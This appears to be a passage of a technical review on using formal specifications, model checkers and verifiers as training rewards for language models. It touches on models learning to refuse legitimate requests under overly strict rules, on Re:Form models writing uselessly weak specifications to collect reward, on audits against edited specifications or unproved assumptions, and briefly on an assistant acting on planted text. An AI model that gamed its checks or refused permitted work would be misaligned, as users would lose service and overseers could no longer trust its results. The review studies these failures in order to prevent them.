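A formula can also be valid but rule nothing out. The final formula in Li and colleagues' main example includes the condition *eventually p or always not p*, where *p* means that the car drives straight for 200 metres. Every possible journey satisfies this condition, because the car either drives straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. AutoSafeLTL's safety test can't catch the problem because it checks only whether the formula permits anything unsafe. Even a formula that no journey could satisfy would pass, because it permits nothing.

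A rule written in English sometimes has two meanings. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. The unprotected assistant broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in only 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. Both readings can be written as valid formulas, but a reward based on the stricter one would train the assistant to ask for confirmation far more often.

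### Too strict, too permissive or wrong

A specification is too strict if it rejects some correct outputs and accepts no incorrect ones. It is too permissive if it accepts every correct output and some incorrect ones. It can also make both mistakes, and in the worst case it reverses the rule.

One sentence in the airline policy says basic economy flights cannot be modified. NOMOS turned it into a rule that blocks every update to the flights on a basic economy booking. But another part of the policy lets these passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, so the rule blocked legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rule had the same flaw, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

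Suppose a developer used this rule as a reward. A passenger asks for an upgrade, and in four attempts the model upgrades her once and refuses three times. The upgrade earns 0 and each refusal earns 1, so group-relative training makes the only correct answer less likely. In preference optimisation, a refusal would also become the preferred answer. A rule that is too strict therefore tends to teach a model to refuse.

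NOMOS's test for one sentence of the banking policy is too permissive. The sentence bans any change that the customer didn't ask for, which should stop the unrequested payments to known payees, but the test counts a payment as requested whenever the payee is in the history. A similar rule for a travel assistant checked only that the user had requested some change. The user had asked for an email, and the rule allowed the assistant to also create a calendar event that planted text had prompted. Another compilation of the same travel policy happened to produce a rule that would have blocked the event.

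If the reward is a permissive rule, the requested payment and the unrequested one both earn 1, so training does not discourage the unrequested payment. A model may learn to produce the incorrect output if that is easier than producing the correct one.

A telecom company's policy requires the assistant to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but NOMOS reversed this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. The rule used a real tool and predicate, so it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Used as a reward, it would train the assistant to stop requesting overdue payments and would not penalize a request to a customer who owed nothing.

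### What imperfect formulas do to trained predictors

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect training. The researchers had three open-weight language models write formulas for 18 tasks, such as sudoku, digit arithmetic and labelling road scenes. They then used the formulas to train classifiers and compared the results with those from experts' formulas. The language models themselves were not trained.

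In the main experiment, the formula was a hard constraint. A classifier gives each possible output *y* a probability *q(y)*. An added layer sets *q(y)* to zero if *y* violates the formula and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. The classifier therefore can't predict an output that the formula forbids, even if that output is correct.

Permissive formulas did much less harm than strict ones. For a task with visual patterns, one language model wrote a strict formula that accepted only 2% of the valid outputs, and the classifier's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. For a path-finding task, two language models wrote permissive formulas that accepted 1.75 times as many outputs as the expert's. F1 was 0.87 with the expert's formula and only 0.03 and 0.01 lower with theirs.

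This is weak evidence on its own, because 37 of the 41 usable formulas were equivalent to the expert's, leaving only four imperfect ones to compare. F1 also dropped by up to 0.09 with some of the equivalent formulas. Differences in the formula can't explain those drops, so a drop of 0.11 isn't far outside the normal variation.

Shorter task descriptions led to worse formulas and a clearer contrast between the effects of overly strict and overly permissive ones. Another overly strict formula for the visual patterns reduced F1 to 0.54. An overly permissive formula for classifying photographs accepted almost 20 times as many outputs as it should have, but the classifier still scored 0.81, about the same as with formulas equivalent to the expert's. A formula with both kinds of error reduced F1 on a digit-multiplication task from 0.98 to 0.74.

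Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the formulas as a semantic loss, which only penalizes violations. The strict formula from the main experiment again did harm, lowering the share of predictions that obeyed the true rules from 0.66 with no formula to 0.43. Permissive formulas can also do harm. The two for path-finding both raised this share, but F1 rose by 0.07 with one and fell by 0.16 with the other.

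The difference probably arises because the classifiers also learned from labelled examples. Labels can teach a classifier to avoid a wrong answer that a formula permits, but they cannot make it give a right answer that a hard constraint forbids.

The finding could well carry over to supervised fine-tuning of language models on correct answers, with the formula as an extra penalty, because the answers do the same job as the labels. It probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in which the checker's verdict is the only reward, because nothing else teaches the model to avoid a wrong output that the formula accepts. In that setting, a formula that is too permissive is also harder to notice than one that is too strict. A strict formula often keeps rewards low, which gives the developer a reason to investigate, but rewards under a permissive one rise as if the training were working.

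## Ranking a model's answers with a model checker

A developer with a set of formulas can train a model without writing example answers. The model answers each prompt several times, a model checker counts how many formulas each answer satisfies, and preference optimisation makes the answers with higher counts more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for driving instructions, under the name direct preference optimisation via automated feedback (DPO-AF).

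### From instructions to a ranking

A model checker can't read English, so most of the work in DPO-AF goes into turning an answer into something it can check. People first choose a fixed vocabulary of propositions, such as "green traffic light" and "car from left", and four actions (stop, go straight, turn left and turn right). They also draw a model of each kind of junction, which lists the situations a car can meet there and which situation can follow which. The training pairs then come from six steps:

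1. Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model of 2023, receives a task such as "turn right at traffic light" and writes a numbered list of instructions. Repeated sampling gives several different lists.
2. The same model rewrites each list in the fixed vocabulary.
3. A parser turns the rewritten list into a controller, a finite-state machine with about one state per instruction. Each transition has a condition and an action.
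4. Software combines the controller with the model of the junction. The result covers everything the controller could do in every situation the junction model allows.
5. NuSMV, an open-source model checker, tests this combined system against 15 traffic rules in temporal logic, from every possible starting state. It returns a counterexample for each rule that fails.
6. For every two answers to the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer. Four answers therefore give up to six pairs.

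One rule is *always (car from left or pedestrian at right → no right turn)*. Another is *always (pedestrian → eventually stop)*, which is a liveness rule. NuSMV can check it without waiting for a drive to end because the combined system has a finite number of states. The rule sets no deadline for stopping, so a car that stops a mile past the pedestrian still satisfies it.

### A right turn

Before training, Llama2-7B gave sensible-sounding advice for a right turn at a traffic light. The advice was to watch the light, move forward when it turns green and look left for traffic. If no car is coming, the driver should check for pedestrians on the right and then turn "if it is safe".

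NuSMV found a case where this fails. While the controller is checking for pedestrians, the light turns red and a car arrives from the left. The controller has already checked for both, so it makes its right turn in front of the car. Yang and colleagues argue that a person reading the instructions would hardly notice this case.

That is probably true, but the translation is partly at fault. A human driver would understand "if it is safe" to include another look to the left. In step 2, the model rewrote this condition as "if the pedestrian at right is not present", and NuSMV checked only the rewritten version.

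After training, the model gave a shorter answer, in which the driver observes the light, checks for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turns if there is neither. This controller satisfies all 15 rules because it tests both conditions in the same transition as the turn, so nothing can change in between. On a real road, a car could still arrive between the check and the turn. The colour of the light also no longer affects the decision. The 15 rules permit a right turn on red when the way is clear, but a country that forbids it would need another rule.

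### The DPO loss

For each pair of answers, let *a* be the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the original model, and let *b* be the same change for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

*loss = −log σ(β(a − b))*

where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the strength of the preference.

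Suppose *β* is 0.1, *a* is +2 and *b* is −3. The preferred answer is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the original model, and the rejected answer is about one-twentieth as likely. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since *σ(0.5)* is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Before training, *a* and *b* are both zero and the loss is about 0.69, so training has reduced the loss on this pair.

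The loss depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*. Changes of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, although both answers have become less likely. The probability removed from them has gone to other answers, which NuSMV may never have checked.

### What the driving experiment measured

Yang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Llama2-7B on about 3,000 pairs. The average share of the 15 rules satisfied rose from 60% to about 90%. In the published version, this share rose both on the driving tasks used for training and on tasks held out of training.

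The improvement on new tasks is good evidence that the model did more than memorise answers. But Yang and colleagues used the same 15 rules to label the training pairs and score the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would follow a rule it had not trained on. They expected some overfitting to the vocabulary and rules of driving, and argue that it gives stronger guarantees of compliance. It may well be acceptable in a system that only drives, but it doesn't guarantee compliance.

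*LAD-VF*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured how well the training transfers and compared DPO-AF with their newer method of revising the prompt. DPO-AF did better on the 15 driving rules, satisfying 0.978 of them on average against 0.860 for the revised prompts. In a separate test with 20 tasks per robot, both methods scored 0.90 on the outdoor robot they had been developed for. On an indoor delivery robot and a robot arm, which had different rules, DPO-AF fell to 0.63 and 0.75, while the revised prompts scored 0.88 and 0.85. The difference on the arm is too small to mean much with 20 tasks, but the fall on the indoor robot is what one would expect from overfitting.

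NuSMV checks a controller parsed from the instructions, but training changes the language model that wrote them. Yang and colleagues wanted training to make the instructions both safer and easier to rewrite in the fixed vocabulary. An answer can therefore score higher because its wording translates more accurately, even if the driving plan is the same. They don't report how much of the improvement came from this.

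They also ran controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, and checked the recorded traces against five of the 15 rules. After training, each of the five rules held in a larger share of runs. This test is useful because the traffic came from the simulator instead of the hand-drawn junction models. However, the five rules were also used in training, and the simulator ran the parsed controllers.

The proofs depend on how complete the junction models are. Yang and colleagues prove that a rule verified in the model also holds in the real system if the model includes every change the real system allows. Their left-turn example shows what can happen when the model leaves some out. Before training, the language model's instructions were to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and turn. After training, they were to stop if the arrow isn't green and turn if it is. The controller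 built from the first instructions broke a rule, while the one built from the second satisfied all 15 rules, even though it no longer checks for oncoming cars.

In the model of this junction, cars and pedestrians appear only while the arrow isn't green, so the missing check makes no difference. One rule forbids turning when a car comes from the left. The trained controller never checks for such a car, but it satisfies the rule because the model contains none. The proof doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

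Yang and colleagues argue that their guarantees carry over to real roads. They tested an object detector on simulated images and real photographs, and its accuracy at each level of confidence was similar in both. This shows that the detector is consistent, but the proof assumes that the controller sees every pedestrian. A detector that missed the same share of pedestrians in both settings would also pass the test.

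### Counting rules

Ranking by the number of satisfied rules gives a minor rule the same weight as a vital one. Only three of the 15 rules ever require the car to move, and none requires it to complete the turn. A car that never moved would therefore satisfy at least 12 rules, or 80%, which is well above the untrained model's average.

Suppose one answer has the car drive straight at a pedestrian but breaks no other rule, and another has it wait at a green light forever. The first satisfies 14 rules and the second at most 13, so DPO-AF would train the model towards the first. The ranking does nothing to prevent this, though there is no sign that anything this bad happened in the experiment, and the trained answers that Yang and colleagues print do complete their turns.

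Because some rules overlap, some mistakes unintentionally count more than others. For example, a right turn on red in front of a car from the left breaks three rules that forbid it in slightly different terms. Another rule requires only that the car always stops, goes straight or turns. The NuSMV code allows no other actions, so every answer gets that point.

A developer could give each rule a weight, as Elkoussy and Perez did for their agents' procedures, but would then have to decide how many missed green lights are as bad as hitting one pedestrian. Ranking answers in tiers avoids that decision, because no number of minor successes can make up for a failure at a lower, more important tier.

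*TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to write TLA+ specifications by ranking them in tiers. A specification that passes the model checker TLC ranks above one that only parses. To reach the top tier, a specification must also fail the check after software makes a small change to its correctness property. This test catches properties that are always true and so rule nothing out.

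After supervised training, the model reached the top tier on 4 of 30 test problems, and DPO on 343 pairs raised this to 6. A seventh specification passed TLC only because its property was always true, so a ranking based on TLC alone would have counted it as a success. The gain of two problems could easily be due to chance, and the pairs were noisy because Spencer and colleagues broke ties within a tier arbitrarily. Reinforcement learning that started from the same point and included practice at repairing failed specifications reached the top tier on 9 problems.

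### Giving the rule to the model

Another way to avoid weighing rules against each other is to build each preference pair around a single rule. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that steers a simulated quadcopter using camera images and a written task. The model also receives a formula, which might require the quadcopter to keep a certain distance from an obstacle or return before a deadline. The model first learns to imitate flights that satisfy the formula. It then trains on pairs of flights with the same task and similar starting conditions, where one clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it. The preference loss is closely related to DPO's.

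The share of flights that satisfied their formula rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points across the tests, which included formulas absent from training. Success at the written task fell by at most 1.8 points. The original model, used as the baseline, was never given the formulas, so some of the gain must come from giving the model the formula.

Even so, this is stronger evidence of learning to follow rules than DPO-AF provided, because a model that had learned only 15 fixed rules would not be expected to respond correctly to a sixteenth. But the new formulas came from the same generator as the training formulas, so the result may not extend to rules of a very different form.

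### Where the labels and rejected answers come from

In DPO-AF, the rejected answers are the model's own, so training targets mistakes the model makes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program to create rejected answers by altering correct ones. The answers were formal descriptions of planning problems, such as delivering a package by truck. An altered description became a rejected answer if a planner could not solve it or found only a much worse plan.

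This method can produce as many pairs as a developer wants, but the model may practise avoiding mistakes it would never have made. It's unclear from the experiment whether the pairs helped, because Jiang and colleagues report no separate score for DPO. For Llama 3.1-8B, the planner could solve 9.7% of the well-formed descriptions at first, 80.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and 80.7% when its error messages also guided repairs.

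*RepV* (2025) instead gets its labels from a learned classifier, which predicts whether a robot's plan complies with rules written in plain language, so nobody has to write formulas for each new rule. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, and using its labels to refine the planner raised compliance by 10–20%. However, a wrong label can train the planner to break a rule.

### Preference training compared with supervised training

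A developer could also skip the ranking and train only on answers that the model checker finds satisfy every rule. Part of the group behind DPO-AF did this a year later. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) had a language model write robot programs and fine-tuned it only on those that satisfied every safety rule. They report a 30 percent improvement in the probability of a compliant program.

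They also addressed two weaknesses of the driving work. Their software builds the automaton directly from the program the robot will run, without first having a language model rewrite it. The environment model lets any combination of observations follow any other, so it can't leave out a car that appears at the wrong moment.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful comparison of the two kinds of training. It trained models to answer questions with the help of Z3, a solver. The model translates the question into a formal program, runs Z3, reads the result and revises the program if necessary. A larger model first produced about 14,000 example traces. Ganguly and colleagues accepted a trace if its answer was correct and its program was relevant and non-trivial and produced a real verdict from Z3. Supervised training used the accepted traces. DPO (*β* = 0.1)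 then used pairs of traces, one accepted and one that had failed or had weak formal support.

They tested three model sizes on 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each problem. The table gives the share of problems on which all four attempts were correct.

| Parameters | Before training | After supervised training | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
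| 27 billion | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from supervised training. DPO added a little at every size. To account for the extra training DPO involved, Ganguly and colleagues gave another copy of the smallest model more supervised training, using as much computation as DPO had.

All four attempts were correct on 43.9% of 1,000 harder problems with DPO and 44.0% with the extra supervised training, up from 40.9% before either. DPO was slightly ahead on single attempts, at 60.3% against 59.1%. So at this size, ranking had little advantage over more training on good examples.

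A finer ranking didn't help either. When Ganguly and colleagues ranked accepted, weakly supported and failed traces at three separate levels, the share of problems with four correct attempts was 41.9%, lower than with the simpler pairs. The content of the examples mattered far more, as the share was only 12.6% when they trained on final answers without the reasoning and solver calls.

These results favour trying supervised training on compliant answers before building preference pairs, at least when the model already produces some compliant answers or a stronger model can supply them. They may not apply to the driving task, because Ganguly and colleagues had an answer key. Z3 can't check whether a program represents the question correctly, but a wrong final answer often reveals a bad translation. Yang and colleagues had no answer key for a right turn, so an answer that satisfied the formulas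 for the wrong reason would have counted as a good example under either kind of training.

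## Reinforcement learning with rewards from solvers and program verifiers

DPO-AF ranked answers that the model had generated before training began. In reinforcement learning, the checker evaluates new answers throughout training, so the feedback reflects the model's current mistakes. The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Many solvers and program verifiers also return a certificate, and several projects have tried to turn it into a finer-grained reward.

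### One verdict per answer

*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict which inputs make a Java program do the most work. For the paper's QuickSort program, the worst case for three numbers is a list already in order. Conventional tools can derive a formula for this condition, but the number of paths they must explore grows exponentially with the length of the list. The model is therefore given the formulas for a few small sizes and has to write the formula for a larger one.

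The solver Z3 searches for an input that satisfies the model's formula but not the correct one, and then for one that does the reverse. If it proves that neither exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if they look different, and the answer earns a reward of 0.9. Correct formatting earns another 0.1.

The trained model solved 41.08% of 671 test problems, compared with 9.79% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose version of the same model. Because the general-purpose version wasn't trained on the task, the comparison doesn't show how much the solver's feedback contributed. Supervised training on the correct formulas might also have improved the score a lot. Some of the problems may also be easy. In the sample problem Koh and colleagues print, the formula is identical at all four smaller sizes, so copying it would probably have been enough to solve the problem.

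### The group-relative advantage

Koh and colleagues used group-relative training with 16 attempts at each prompt. The score for attempt *i*, which researchers call its advantage, is

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)*

where *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward, and *mean(r)* and *std(r)* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, it scores +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a pass scores higher when passes are rarer.

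Training raises or lowers each token's probability according to this score. The algorithm typically limits the change in one update to about 20%, so that a single lucky attempt doesn't change the model too much. All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so one bad line can lower the probability of every token in the program.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. If all 16 of the model's formulas are wrong but 8 have the correct format, those 8 get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if half the formulas had been right. So on a problem the model can't solve, it learns only about formatting, and the training signal is as strong as it would be for correctness.

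### When every attempt fails

With pass-or-fail rewards, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every advantage is zero.

This happens often on hard tasks. If the model has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. Doubling the group to 16 only lowers this to 44%. At a 1% chance, the shares are 92% for groups of eight and 85% for groups of 16. A group in which every attempt passes has the same problem, but the model has little left to learn from that task.

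Reinforcement learning can fail completely if the model never earns a reward. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) trained models to write access-control policies, which determine who may do what in a computer system. When they skipped supervised training and used only reinforcement learning, their 9-billion-parameter model never wrote a valid policy, so every reward was zero and the model did not improve.

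Supervised training on correct examples can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Developers can also give partial credit to failed attempts, or give the model a hint and let it try again.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for programs in the language Dafny. The models first had supervised training on 3,000 worked examples, then group-relative reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs, with four attempts at each.

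The Dafny verifier was the checker. One reward went to specifications that compile and another to those that the verifier can prove the program satisfies. With these two alone, the model learned to write specifications too weak to be useful. Yan and colleagues therefore added a third reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which requires two logical checks:

- *reference precondition → new precondition*. The new specification must cover every input that the reference covers.
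- *reference precondition → (new postcondition → reference postcondition)*. On those inputs, the new specification must promise at least as much.

For a function that withdraws money, the reference specification might require an amount between 1 and the balance, and guarantee that the balance falls by that amount. A new specification passes both checks if it also covers withdrawals of zero and also guarantees that the account's owner stays the same. One that guarantees only that the balance doesn't rise fails the second check. A postcondition that is always false would pass the second check, because a false statement implies anything, but the verifier could not prove that the program satisfies it.

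The main test used 300 programs that combined several functions, which made them harder than the training programs. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a verifiable specification for 8.3% of them after supervised training and 14.0% after reinforcement learning. The share with a specification at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, or from about 14 programs to 23. Some of this gain may come from the 4,500 extra programs rather than the rewards.

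When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained without the third reward, the strength of its specifications kept falling. Adding the reward stopped the decline, but the model then produced slightly fewer verifiable specifications.

This reward needs a reference for every program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references. For about 8% of programs, at least one of the trained model's 128 attempts included a meaningful postcondition that the reference lacked.

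### Partial credit from a program verifier

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the task. The specification is fixed, and the model writes the program and its proof. The proof consists of annotations, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. Without these annotations, the verifier often can't prove that a correct program meets its specification. In a second task, annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and writes only the annotations.

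The models were versions of Qwen with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The verifiers were Dafny's own and Nagini, which checks Python programs. In each attempt, the model had up to 20 turns to run the program, call the verifier, read which parts of the proof failed and revise its work. It could submit several versions, and the best one counted.

A verifier breaks the question of whether a program meets its specification into many smaller claims, known as proof obligations. The reward is based on the share of these that the verifier can prove. Suppose the specification calls for four postconditions and two safety checks, such as staying within the bounds of an array. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety checks a weight of 0.5. If one of each fails, the score is

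*(1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/2) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67*

Software counts the obligations before the attempt begins, so the model can't raise its score by giving itself easier things to prove. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2.

Suppose four attempts all fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. A pass-or-fail reward would give all four a reward of zero. With partial credit, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training favours the attempt that came closest. If the first attempt had succeeded and scored 3, the other three would have fallen below the average. The bonus therefore keeps training from favouring good partial proofs once the model can find complete ones.

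In annotation repair, the obligations also include claims that are not shown to the model. Software takes each annotation from a reference proof, inserts it into the model's program as a claim, and tests whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

An audit, which overrides the verifier, compares the submitted specification with the original and rejects any change. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. A submission that changes the specification loses the bonus and another 1 point, so it scores at most 0. A submission with an unproved assumption loses 3 points, so it scores at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. A partial proof that passes the audit scores between 0 and 1.

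The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench problems that the 35-billion-parameter model solved. DafnyBench is a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The pass-or-fail version used the same environment, settings and number of training steps.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised, on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
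| Partial credit, bonus and penalties | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The 22.5-point gain in code generation is the best evidence here that a finer reward can help. Ma and colleagues attribute it to groups in which every attempt fails. This explanation is plausible, but the untrained model did about equally well on both tasks, so its average success rate can't explain why the gain in annotation repair was only 1.5 points. The comparison also changes the whole reward, including the penalties, so it doesn't show what partial credit alone would achieve.

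All the trained results are slightly too high because Ma and colleagues picked the version of each model that did best on the held-out problems. They did this for every method, so it shouldn't favour any one of them much.

The 93.5% result also depends on two models. Ma and colleagues first trained a specialist in annotation repair and froze its weights. During code generation, the specialist rewrites the annotations in every submission, and the better of the two versions counts. The main model can therefore get credit for a correct program even if its own proof is incomplete. A separate run without a specialist reached 88.7%, well above the pass-or-fail version, even though that version had its own specialist.

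Some of the skill carried over to another language. On a set of Rust problems, with a verifier the model had never used in training, its code generation success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

In a harder test, the model had to fix real faults in Python projects. It submitted each repair with a verified Nagini program that described the correct behaviour. The verifier checks only the Nagini program, so the repair was checked with the projects' own tests. With the specialist, training raised the share of faults fixed from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the reward also depended on those tests, so the result doesn't show that learning to write proofs makes a model better at repairs.

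### Hints from failed checks

Access-control policies are a good subject for Zhou and colleagues because a small mistake can give the wrong people access. In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers make payments only during office hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company's network. If a policy states the network exception as a separate rule, managers on that network can also make payments at night.

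Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote policies in Cedar, a language for access control, and a symbolic checker compared each policy with a plan. Some checks in the plan set the most that a policy may allow, and others set the least that it must allow. A third group requires the policy to allow at least one request of a certain kind, so that people can still do their jobs. A failed check comes with a description and often a counterexample, such as a payment request at 10 p.m. from the company's network.

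Supervised training on 4,386 verified policies gave most of the improvement. It raised the smaller model's success rate from 2.67% to 42.93% and the larger model's from 28.80% to 46.40%. Ma and colleagues found that supervised training did harm. The results probably differ because their untrained model could already solve two-thirds of the problems, and imitating finished proofs gave it no practice at repairing failed ones. The smaller Qwen model, by contrast, often couldn't write valid Cedar at all.

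After supervised training, nearly every policy was valid, but the models still failed every attempt on about a third of the prompts (38.57% of groups for the smaller model and 33.06% for the larger). Zhou and colleagues then compared six ways of continuing training with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 375 test policies that passed every check.

| Feedback from the checker | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
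|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 42.93% | 46.40% |
| Pass or fail | 43.47% | 44.80% |
| Share of checks passed | 42.13% | 46.93% |
| Which checks passed | 43.73% | 43.47% |
| Descriptions of failures, to revise failed policies | 42.67% | 46.13% |
| Descriptions of failures, for a copy of the model that acts as teacher | 43.73% | 45.60% |
| Descriptions and counterexamples, as hints for new attempts | 46.93% | 48.00% |

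Partial credit had almost no effect here, unlike in the code-generation result, possibly because passing more checks doesn't always bring a policy closer to being correct. For example, a policy that allows nothing passes every check that sets a maximum, although Zhou and colleagues included a safeguard against such policies.

The method in the last row, RAISE-OC, applies only when all eight attempts fail. Software writes a separate hint for each of the checks that the attempts failed most often, up to four. The model makes eight new attempts with these hints, and an attempt earns a reward only if its whole plan passes.

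The model won't have hints when people use it, so the training has to correct for them. The algorithm multiplies each token's contribution by the token's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If a token had probability 0.6 with the hint but 0.06 without it, the token counts a tenth as much. The model therefore gets the most credit for solutions it could nearly have found without the hint. Without this correction, the same hints raised the smaller model's score by 1.34 points instead of 4.00.

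These gains amount to 15 extra policies for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Zhou and colleagues trained each version only once, so the second gain could easily be chance. On 221 problems from another source, the smaller model scored 43.44% with hints and 42.53% with pass-or-fail rewards, a difference of two policies. The larger model scored 2.71 points higher with hints than with pass-or-fail rewards.

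When the smaller model received the descriptions and counterexamples after a failure and could revise its policy, its success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00%. A second attempt without them added only 2 points. Training with hints achieved about 4 points of that 21-point gain, so a company that can run the checker whenever it writes a policy would do better to keep using it.

The most striking result came from an experiment on a single invented organisation with fixed roles and actions. With only general supervised training, the model solved 7.81% of 256 test cases. After training on 1,024 of the organisation's cases, it solved 94.92%. The test cases combined rules in new ways, but the kinds of rules were familiar. A teacher copy of the model also saw verified correct policies, so the experiment doesn't show how much a checker's feedback would help without them.

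### From an error message to a reward for each token

All these methods reduce the checker's feedback to a single number for the whole answer, but a compiler's error message also gives the line where the compiler found the problem. In *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024), a symbolic tool checks the model's answer and returns a certificate with this kind of detail, which software converts into a separate reward for each token. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, can then use these rewards to update the model.

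In their first task, the model translates a description of each line of a program into C++. The rewards follow three rules:

- Tokens on a line where the compiler finds an error earn 0.
- The other tokens in a program that doesn't compile earn 1.
- Every token in a program that compiles earns 1 plus the share of tests the program passes.

If a ten-line program has an error on line 6, the tokens on that line receive a reward of 0 and those on the other nine lines receive 1. If the model fixes the error and the program passes three of four tests, every token receives 1.75.

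A compiler reports an error where it detects it, which may not be where the model made the mistake. If the model doesn't declare a variable on line 2, the compiler reports the error on line 6, where the program first uses the variable. The tokens on line 2 then get a reward of 1, and those on line 6 get 0 even if line 6 is correct.

Jha and colleagues trained three small code models. After supervised training, 11.31% of CodeGemma-2B's programs compiled and 9.00% also passed every test. These shares rose to 54.89% and 12.77% after reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole program, and to 63.95% and 28.80% with token rewards. The other two models also did better with token rewards, which raised the share of programs passing every test from 9.22% to 16.09% in one and from 3.88% to 14.51% in the other.

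This comparison doesn't show that the token rewards alone produced the gain, because the baseline rewarded a program only for compiling, while the token rewards also depended on the tests. Rewarding only compilation does little to train a model to pass tests. For one of the models, StableCode-3B, the baseline quadrupled the share of programs that compiled, but slightly fewer programs passed every test than before.

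### Rules of chemistry

The chemistry experiments are a fairer comparison because both versions used the same checks. The models wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the software package RDKit checked them for errors such as an unclosed ring or an atom with too many bonds. If RDKit could locate the error, only the character responsible lost its reward; otherwise, the whole answer lost its reward.

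Each of the three tasks also had a rule about its content:

- When the model predicts the product of a reaction, any atom that wasn't in the ingredients earns nothing.
- When it works backwards from a product to the ingredients, the whole answer loses its reward if an atom of the product is missing from them.
- When it designs a molecule from a description, the whole answer loses its reward if it lacks a group of atoms that the description requires.

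The first rule is weaker than the conservation law that Joung and colleagues built into FlowER. The reactions in the data often leave out by-products, so the checker has to allow atoms to disappear, and it would accept a predicted product that had lost half its atoms.

The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the reference.

| Task | Model | Supervised training | One reward per answer | Token rewards |
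|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule | Mistral-7B | 1.1% | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Design a molecule | Galactica-1.3B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Predict the product | Mistral-7B | 7.2% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Predict the product | Galactica-1.3B | 8.0% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Find the ingredients | Mistral-7B | 23.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| Find the ingredients | Galactica-1.3B | 22.3% | 26.1% | 34.5% |

Token rewards did better in all six comparisons. The problems had several possible answers, so the true success rates may be higher than these figures.

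Token rewards both show where the error is and give partial credit, because a molecule with one bad character still earns some reward for the rest. Jha and colleagues didn't test a version that gave every token the same partial score, which would have separated the two effects. Their results hint that locating the error doesn't explain all of the improvement. For Galactica, the advantage over a single reward was 8.1 points in predicting products, where the checker can locate the extra atoms, and 8.4 points in finding ingredients, where a missing atom removes the reward for the whole answer.

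### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Jha and colleagues had two small models propose one step at a time, while a search procedure kept the most promising steps. A computer algebra system, SymPy, checked the proposals, and each token received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

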